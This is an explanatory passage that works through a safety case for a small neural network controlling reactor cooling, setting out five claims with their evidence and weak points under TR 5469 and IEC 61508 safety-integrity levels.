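A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a chemical company wants a small neural network to adjust the cooling of a reactor, with a conventional shutdown system as backup. Under TR 5469, the network is a class II technology at level C. As in the earlier SIL 2 example, the company will accept the vessel bursting from overheating once in 2,000 years.

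In that example the reactor lost cooling once in ten years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the learned controller is no worse, the company would need 30 years of operation without a demand on the shutdown. It therefore assumes one demand a year from all causes, a rate that three years of operation without a demand would support. The shutdown's probability of failure must then be at most 0.0005, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

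| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shutdown fails in at most 5 of 10,000 demands | Failure records for its parts, regular tests, and assessment under IEC 61508 | None specific to AI |
| 2. The shutdown has to act at most once a year | Simulated operation, then a supervised trial | No adequate plant record for the first three years |
| 3. The shutdown works from every state the controller can cause | Calculation of reachable states, assuming the worst actions the equipment allows | Depends on the plant model |
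| 4. No single fault disables the controller and the shutdown together | Separate sensors, valves and power supplies, and a review of anything shared | Separate tests of the two systems cannot show it |
| 5. The company knows every reaction that could overheat the vessel | Laboratory heating tests and accident records | No evidence can show that the list is complete |

Claim 1 is the strongest because it involves no AI. It is also expensive to support, since a SIL 3 shutdown will probably need duplicate valves and sensors. The company is buying this conventional equipment to make up for evidence it cannot yet provide about the network.

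Claim 2 is the only one that depends on the network's weights. At the start, the company can run the controller on a simulator and then let operators approve each setting, as the Yokkaichi plant did for six months. Neither step shows how often the controller will cause a demand when it acts alone, so the assessor has to accept the assumption provisionally. The company then has to count every demand and withdraw the controller if there are too many. The count starts again after retraining, but claims 1, 3 and 4 stay valid as long as the equipment and its limits don't change.

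The evidence for claim 3 is mathematical, but the plant model needs support from measurements. The company can compare the model with the real reactor during normal operation and small, deliberate disturbances. It can't safely heat the reactor to the edge of a runaway, so for the most dangerous states it must rely on laboratory data and a margin for error. That margin must also cover a build-up of unreacted material.

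Claim 5 would have failed at Louisville. Heating samples of the sugar in a laboratory before designing the controls would have exposed the hazard there. Such tests would not necessarily reveal a reaction with a contaminant that nobody thought to add to the sample. A conventional controller has the same gap, so it is no reason to reject the network specifically, but the safety case should state it openly.

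If the network also decides when to shut the reactor down (level A1), claim 1 depends on the network too. If the network is allowed a tenth of the shutdown's failures, it may fail in at most 5 of 100,000 demands. Showing this by testing alone would take about 60,000 independent demands without a failure, which only a simulator could supply. Using a plain temperature trip to start the shutdown instead would avoid this problem.

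If the network instead had to choose between venting and waiting after the shutdown failed, the company could not write claim 1 in a testable form, because nobody has specified the right choice for every accident.
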